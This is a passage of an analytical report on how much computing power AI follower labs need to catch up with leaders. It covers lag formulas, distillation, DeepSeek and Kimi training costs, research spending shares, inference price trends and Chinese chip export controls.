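On this estimate, K3 took about two to five times as much compute as K2.5, for which Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot also reports that K3's design and training recipe were about 2.5 times as efficient as those of Kimi K2, released in July 2025. That one-year gain is close to the threefold annual gain assumed earlier for the whole field. So Moonshot probably improved its model by using more compute as well as finding better methods, and K3 is poor evidence that compute no longer matters.

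It also does not refute SemiAnalysis' claim as worded, because K3 did not reach the frontier. But it counts against the view that a shortage of computing keeps Chinese companies far behind. Whether Moonshot was short of computing for this run is unknown.

K3 also wasn't especially cheap to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts it with R1, which had sold at a large discount to comparable American models. Artificial Analysis calculated that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in its main index, about half as much as Opus 4.8 and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the private office tasks, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. A developer that saves on training by following the frontier can spend more on computing each time someone uses its model.

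### What the lag formula predicts

Turning round the lag formula from the section on formal models gives the spending gap R that a measured lag implies. With the same assumptions as before (methods three times as efficient each year, 1.49 times as much computing per dollar and a constant budget for the follower), a four-month lag gives

R = (3 × 1.49)^(4/12) ≈ 1.65

A seven-month lag gives 2.4. The leader should therefore be spending about two thirds more than the follower, or at most a few times as much.

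The actual gap is much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. For a tenfold gap, the formula predicts a lag of 18 months, far longer than any of the recent averages.

But company spending covers much more than final training runs, so Anthropic could outspend a rival tenfold without using ten times the compute to train each model. On the other hand, the comparison combines two Chinese companies, so if they spent equal amounts, Anthropic spent over twenty times as much as each.

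Estimates for individual training runs are closer to what the formula needs and also show gaps of about tenfold. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 differ by a factor of 11, though the GPT-5 estimate is also speculative.

These figures count operations, so hardware prices don't affect them and only better methods can close the gap. At the threefold rate, methods improve 1.5-fold in R1's 130-day lag and 1.7-fold in the 173 days between GPT-5 and K2.5. That leaves a factor of about seven in each case that something else must explain. The factor for K2.5 is slightly too high because K2.5 had not quite matched GPT-5.

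The comparison also depends on which model is chosen as the leader. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times as many as for K2.5, which scored slightly higher six and a half months later. A follower can match an inefficient model without doing anything remarkable, as with Grok 3 in Scher's analysis.

The formula's assumptions may also be wrong. The next table shows the spending gap that each lag implies under the previous section's faster rates of progress, first if the follower's budget stays constant and then if it grows 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of leading models has historically.

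| Yearly gain from methods | 4 months, constant budget | 7 months, constant budget | 4 months, growing budget | 7 months, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.9 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 13 |
| 57-fold | 4.4 | 13 | 6.7 | 28 |

A tenfold gap is consistent with a seven-month lag if methods improve at least 16-fold a year and the follower's budget grows quickly, but it is not consistent with a four-month lag under any of these assumptions. But Scher's 16-fold and 57-fold rates may already include gains from distillation, so using them to explain why followers catch up quickly is partly circular.

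### What could make up the difference

Better hardware contributes very little over such short periods. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, a dollar buys 14% more computing after four months and 26% more after seven. On a logarithmic scale, a 14% gain covers about 6% of a tenfold gap. Companies that rented chips in 2026 often did not get even these gains, because rents rose for much of the year.

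Followers can copy published methods whether or not computing gets cheaper. But this copying can't explain why the measured lag is shorter than the formula predicts, because the formula already assumes that the follower has every method immediately.

A breakthrough may be an exception, since the first version of a new method often uses more compute than it needs. Within months of OpenAI announcing o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using about half the compute by Epoch AI's estimate. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

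Unpublished methods also spread when researchers change companies. This doesn't depend on chip prices either, but Epoch AI doubts that it favours followers. Staff move in both directions, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Leaders can also read the papers and study the open models that followers publish.

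Distillation is the best candidate, because it helps followers much more than leaders, who have already developed the capabilities. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models on R1's outputs, using only about four billion tokens of examples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 7 billion scored 49%, compared with 72% for R1.

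Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but not tenfold. If it cuts a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, the lag formula predicts a wait of about seven months, the historical average for Chinese models, instead of 18. A sixfold cut would shorten the wait to about four months. These calculations show that distillation's effect could be large enough to explain the lag, but not how much any company used it.

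Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. The Decoder reported that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same accusation against Moonshot after K3's release, and K3's poor cybersecurity results seemed to support it. Those results are weak evidence of distillation, because a company that trained its model without help could also have neglected cybersecurity. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs computing power for that.

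Cheaper computing helps distillation a little by lowering the price of the leader's outputs. 凤凰网 gives Fable 5's list price as $50 per million output tokens, so four billion tokens would cost $200,000. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost up to $5 million at the same price. Access is probably the greater difficulty, since a leader can block suspicious customers or keep its best model private. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

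Part of the gap in computing spending between companies comes from what leaders spend on serving users. If Anthropic used half of its computing to serve users and a smaller rival used a quarter, a tenfold gap in total spending would leave a 6.7-fold gap in computing for research and training. The predicted lag would then fall from 18 months to 15. Serving costs cannot explain the tenfold gaps between individual training runs. Serving costs also have little to do with chip prices, because a leader serves more users when its products are popular.

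A follower can avoid most of the cost of training, whatever the price of chips, by starting from an open-weight model. According to Fortune, the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, and the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its own model. Repeating K2.5's training would cost about $15 million in rented computing at October 2026 prices, none of which a developer has to pay if it downloads the weights.

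Open weights help the developers of the best open models less, because they have no better open model to start from. They can build on their own last release or train on a closed model's outputs, but eventually someone has to pay for a larger training run. Users of the largest open models also need a lot of hardware. K3 is too big for a standard server with eight B200 chips, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Cheaper computing makes a bigger difference to these users than it did to Moonshot's lag, because they pay for the chips for as long as they run the model.

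## Where computing power still limits followers

Developers who can't start from someone else's model must pay for a full training run. The best-known cost figures come from DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for V3, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Neither figure includes the research that preceded the run. Followers must also find enough chips in one place and pay to run their models.

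### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The R1 figures come from a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
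| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1-Zero was a trial version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek then used its answers to prepare training examples for R1.

V3's reported 2.8 million GPU-hours are plausible, although Sanderson and colleagues note that some observers doubted the model could have been so cheap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

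The dollar figure is a calculated rental cost that DeepSeek did not actually pay, because it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. At the H100's 2023 price of about $30,000, that many chips would cost about $61 million, not counting the servers, network and building. A follower that cannot rent chips has to pay that larger sum, although it can reuse them.

DeepSeek states that the V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The total also excludes the cost of the internal R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from during post-training. Learning from those outputs helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours. The R1 total excludes the cost of V3's base model, from which R1 started, and of preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. Those experiments gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the method on a model about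 twenty times as large.

A follower can skip much of this because DeepSeek published both the method and the weights. Repeating the R1 work from V3's base model would take 512 chips about twelve days. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the R1-Zero stage alone raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The computing needed to copy R1 would cost roughly $294,000 for someone who already has a suitable base model, and twenty times as much for someone who has to train one first.

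### Research computing at three companies

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much computing its earlier experiments used, but spending at three other companies gives an idea of the share that experiments usually take. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

To find the share that went to final training runs, they estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it into dollars with the formula in the first section. Because companies pay for computing some months before a model comes out, they matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for chip rents, utilisation and undisclosed model sizes.

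| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Research computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, a final run of $5.6 million would go with $25 million to $58 million of research computing.

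The table also gives a rough limit on how much a follower can save by learning from a leader. A company that copied OpenAI's final runs and needed no experiments of its own would spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI. By the lag formula, a tenfold saving is equivalent to waiting about 18 months for costs to fall. MiniMax's research spending per dollar of final runs was lower than OpenAI's by a factor of 2.4, which is equivalent to about seven months, and Z.ai's smaller saving is equivalent to about two. Both companies still spent most of their research money on work other than training the models they released.

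These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, much the same as Z.ai's. Z.ai's reported spending covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share for final runs may be lower than the table shows. The assumed utilisation for reinforcement learning is also unclear, because the article's main text gives 5% to 20% and its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Denain and Wu think that three companies are too few to show whether followers need less experimentation.

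The shares also measure spending rather than operations. During research, chips sit idle more often while engineers fix failed jobs or wait between runs, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both, but a follower still needs to run the same number of experiments.

### Inventing a method and copying one

Much of a leader's research computing goes into finding methods that work. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing it took to develop each method. He listed 36 methods used in the main stage of training by two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the researchers'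 hardware.

The next table shows some of his estimates, with the operations converted into rent at the October 2026 price.

| Method | Purpose | Operations | Rental cost | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $23 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $45 | Not known |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $100 | 0.09 |
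| RMSNorm | Rescales values in the network | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $350 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention on a GPU | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,600 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training among chips | Negligible | Negligible | 51 |

ZeRO is one of nine methods that needed almost no operations. Several of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check that the results are right without training a whole model. However, researchers may still need many chips at once for a short time to test the method at scale.

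Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under strict limits on computing. They could have developed about half with no more operations than were used to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100s, which fit in one server and rent for about $22 an hour. He concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow the invention of new methods much, and that researchers short of computing would find ways to use less.

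Copying a method at a leader's scale can take far more computing than inventing it. The experiments that introduced the transformer would cost about $100 today. V3, a descendant of the transformer, would cost about 75,000 times as much to train. Hardware limits a small research group mainly in testing a method on large models and then using it, and much less in coming up with the idea or first trying it out.

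But Barnett counted only published experiments, and many experiments fail or never appear in the paper. *DeepLoop* (2026), which introduces a way of training networks that reuse the same layers, gives a rare breakdown. Its published experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and unpublished trials took another 7,000. If other papers are similar, inventing a method takes about three times as much computing as Barnett's approach would count.

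Barnett's analysis also leaves out later tests at larger scale and methods that companies keep secret. It counts every method equally, although a few matter far more than the rest. The transformer fits easily under either limit, but the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, which included a model almost fifty times the size of GPT-2, would have exceeded the limit on operations.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson gives more weight to such cases and expects a shortage of chips to slow their discovery. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Renting a hundred H100s for a month costs about $200,000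 at the October 2026 price. A well-funded start-up could afford a few such experiments, but most university groups could not run them routinely.

Barnett's data support Josephson on the direction of change. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year by the estimate Barnett used, or 1.49-fold by Epoch AI's newer one. Spending on the experiments behind a new method therefore rose by 70% to 95% a year. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $2.6 million at October 2026 rents. A group with a fixed budget can afford a smaller share of this research each year.

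### Computing as research labour

Computing and staff used to be separate items in a laboratory's budget, as in the GPT-3 estimates in the first section. AI agents now write code, start experiments and monitor training runs, so a laboratory can pay for computing to do some of the research work that used to require staff.

OpenAI's use of agents has grown very quickly. The median researcher there generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, up to a fourfold rise in about three months. Emberson finds an even faster recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling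 roughly every month*.

Over 230 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $550,000 a year for each researcher. This is based on list prices, which normally include a profit margin, so the same work probably costs OpenAI less. A follower that buys its AI from a leader pays the full price. If a hundred researchers each used as much as OpenAI's median researcher does, their use would cost about $55 million a year, or almost 40% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

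It is harder to measure how much research this produces. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as the use of agents grew. But the company's researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Most of the agents' work was coding, evaluation and fixing problems, with little high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half the cases.

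Small teams can also buy research labour this way, and much more cheaply. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a month of AI-assisted work on computer models of living cells that cost $7,703. Of this, $4,040 went on chips, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and about $3,340 went on DeepSeek's V4 models. The median OpenAI researcher uses that much AI in a day and a half. The agents processed 75 billion tokens, but the service had already processed and stored all except 1.4 billion of them, and providers charge much less for stored text.

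The two kinds of spending also depend on each other, because agents that suggest and write more experiments are of little use to a laboratory without the chips to run those experiments. In the cell project, the experiments still cost more than the agents. A leader can increase both kinds of spending at once and use its own unreleased models, while a follower must use open models or whatever models the leader sells.

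### The price of a fixed score and the cost of the best one

The agents a follower can buy do get cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast by calculating what it cost to run a complete test on each model. This cost was the number of tokens the model used multiplied by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can use so many that each answer is expensive even when the price per token is low.

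They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to late 2025:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

β₂ measures how prices change over time at a fixed score. The table shows the resulting yearly fall in price. "Best-value models" are those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Test | Best-value models (90% confidence interval) | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
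|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold | 4.6-fold |
| AIME practice problems, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.6-fold | No estimate |

The software result is based on so few models that it is consistent with no fall at all. Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science test, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

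Gundlach and colleagues think that open-weight models show technical progress most clearly, because any provider can offer them and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The study uses an estimate that hardware improved 1.43-fold a year. Dividing the open-weight results by that figure leaves a gain of about 3.2-fold a year from better methods. Cheaper hardware then explains about a quarter of the fall in price, as in the earlier calculation for training.

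But over the same period, the cost of running the science test rose and the cost of running the software test stayed roughly flat, with some models costing thousands of dollars to test. Developers had used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer. A follower can therefore match last year's standard of work for a fraction of last year's price, but offering the best answers available costs about as much per task as before, or more.

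Higher testing costs also make research more expensive, because a laboratory has to test every promising version of its model. Tests on long, multi-step tasks cost the most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that academic groups can no longer afford some evaluations.

### Generated answers inside training

DeepSeek's recipe for R1 shows how many answers a model has to generate during reinforcement learning. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 512. Each answer could run to 32,768 tokens, so the model might generate as many as 16.8 million tokens before its parameters changed. If the answers were as long as the average example in R1's later training data, about 5,400 tokens, each step would need about 2.7 million tokens.

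Utilisation is lower at this stage because the chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. At 10% utilisation, which is within the range in Denain and Wu's main text, 10²⁴ operations would cost $7.7 million at the October 2026 rent, compared with $2.6 million at 30%. Guo and colleagues say their approach needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power for this stage.

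A developer that cannot get the best training chips can still move much of its reinforcement learning onto weaker ones. Separate copies of a model can write answers independently, so the chips do not need fast connections across a whole cluster. This work also depends more on memory than on raw speed.

### Large clusters and long contracts

The main stage of training is much less flexible. Thousands of chips work on one model and have to exchange their results at every step, so a single slow or broken machine can delay all the others. Chips spread across different providers cannot easily do this work, even if their combined speed is high enough.

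Cost figures in GPU-hours don't show how many chips a training run needs at once. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training took less than two months on 2,048 chips. A follower with 64 similar chips would pay the same total rent but wait almost five years. Even at the low end of estimates, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed nearly five years for OpenAI's 2024 frontier run, and the result would have been far out of date by then.

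Leading laboratories sign long contracts for such clusters. At the five-year rents estimated earlier for GB300s, $2.30 to $4.45 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips would cost between $2.0 billion and $3.9 billion over the contract. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Moonshot's latest funding round, one of the largest by a follower, raised $3.5 billion. The contract would take most or all of that.

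Falling chip prices make such a commitment riskier. If computing per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, new chips at the end of a five-year contract will offer about seven times as much computing per dollar as the ones the customer is still paying for. A leader with steady revenue can accept that risk, and the contract also secures its supply of chips in a shortage. A follower that waits for cheaper chips may find that others have already reserved them.

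### Export controls and Chinese chips

For Chinese developers, American export controls can matter more than price. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips. Liang had an interest in blaming the bans, but the V3 report shows that his engineers put considerable effort into working around weaker hardware.

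DeepSeek used H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips. Its engineers rearranged the training so that chips exchanged data while calculating and spent little time waiting. They also used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, which they said nobody had shown to be effective on such a large model before. A follower with less skilled engineers would have got much less out of the same chips.

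Chinese companies have since begun to train large models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as V3 required. Judging by the company's description of their memory, the chips are probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, and on 50,000 of those the run would take about 33 days.

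Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible, but the company has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat scores well below the leading models in outside tests. The case is good evidence that a rich Chinese company can complete a very large run without Nvidia chips, but not that it can do so efficiently.

How far Chinese chips fall short of Nvidia's depends on the task. According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest generation. Cunningham considers this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models. For training at the frontier, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much as eight to ten Huawei Ascend chips, because training needs more raw speed and constant communication between chips.

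Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about five days on 50,000 GB300s and about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the Huawei cluster works. Finishing in 30 days would take about 81,000 of the Huawei chips. Seven weeks is not long to wait for one model, but these figures cover only the final run. Cunningham thinks that run may be a fifth or less of the project's total computing, which agrees with the shares at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. He estimates that the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year.

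Views differ on how much the controls slow Chinese developers. Barnett thinks they will hardly affect the invention of new methods, since rival countries already have enough chips for experiments of the usual size. Josephson expects them to delay discoveries that need large experiments, but not to stop progress altogether. Cunningham argues that they raise costs and influence how Chinese companies design their models, but have less and less effect on whether those companies can build them at all. The three are mostly describing different stages of development. Chinese laboratories can run small experiments and complete single large training runs, and the controls probably hinder them most in the stage between, when they need a large cluster for months to test ideas at scale.

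More Chinese chips will help only if they are of the right kind. Several companies besides Huawei make them, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. But their chips use different software, connections and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several brands. A laboratory can use the other brands for experiments and for serving users, which frees its Huawei chips for training. Its supply of Huawei chips depends on China's output of processors and advanced memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.
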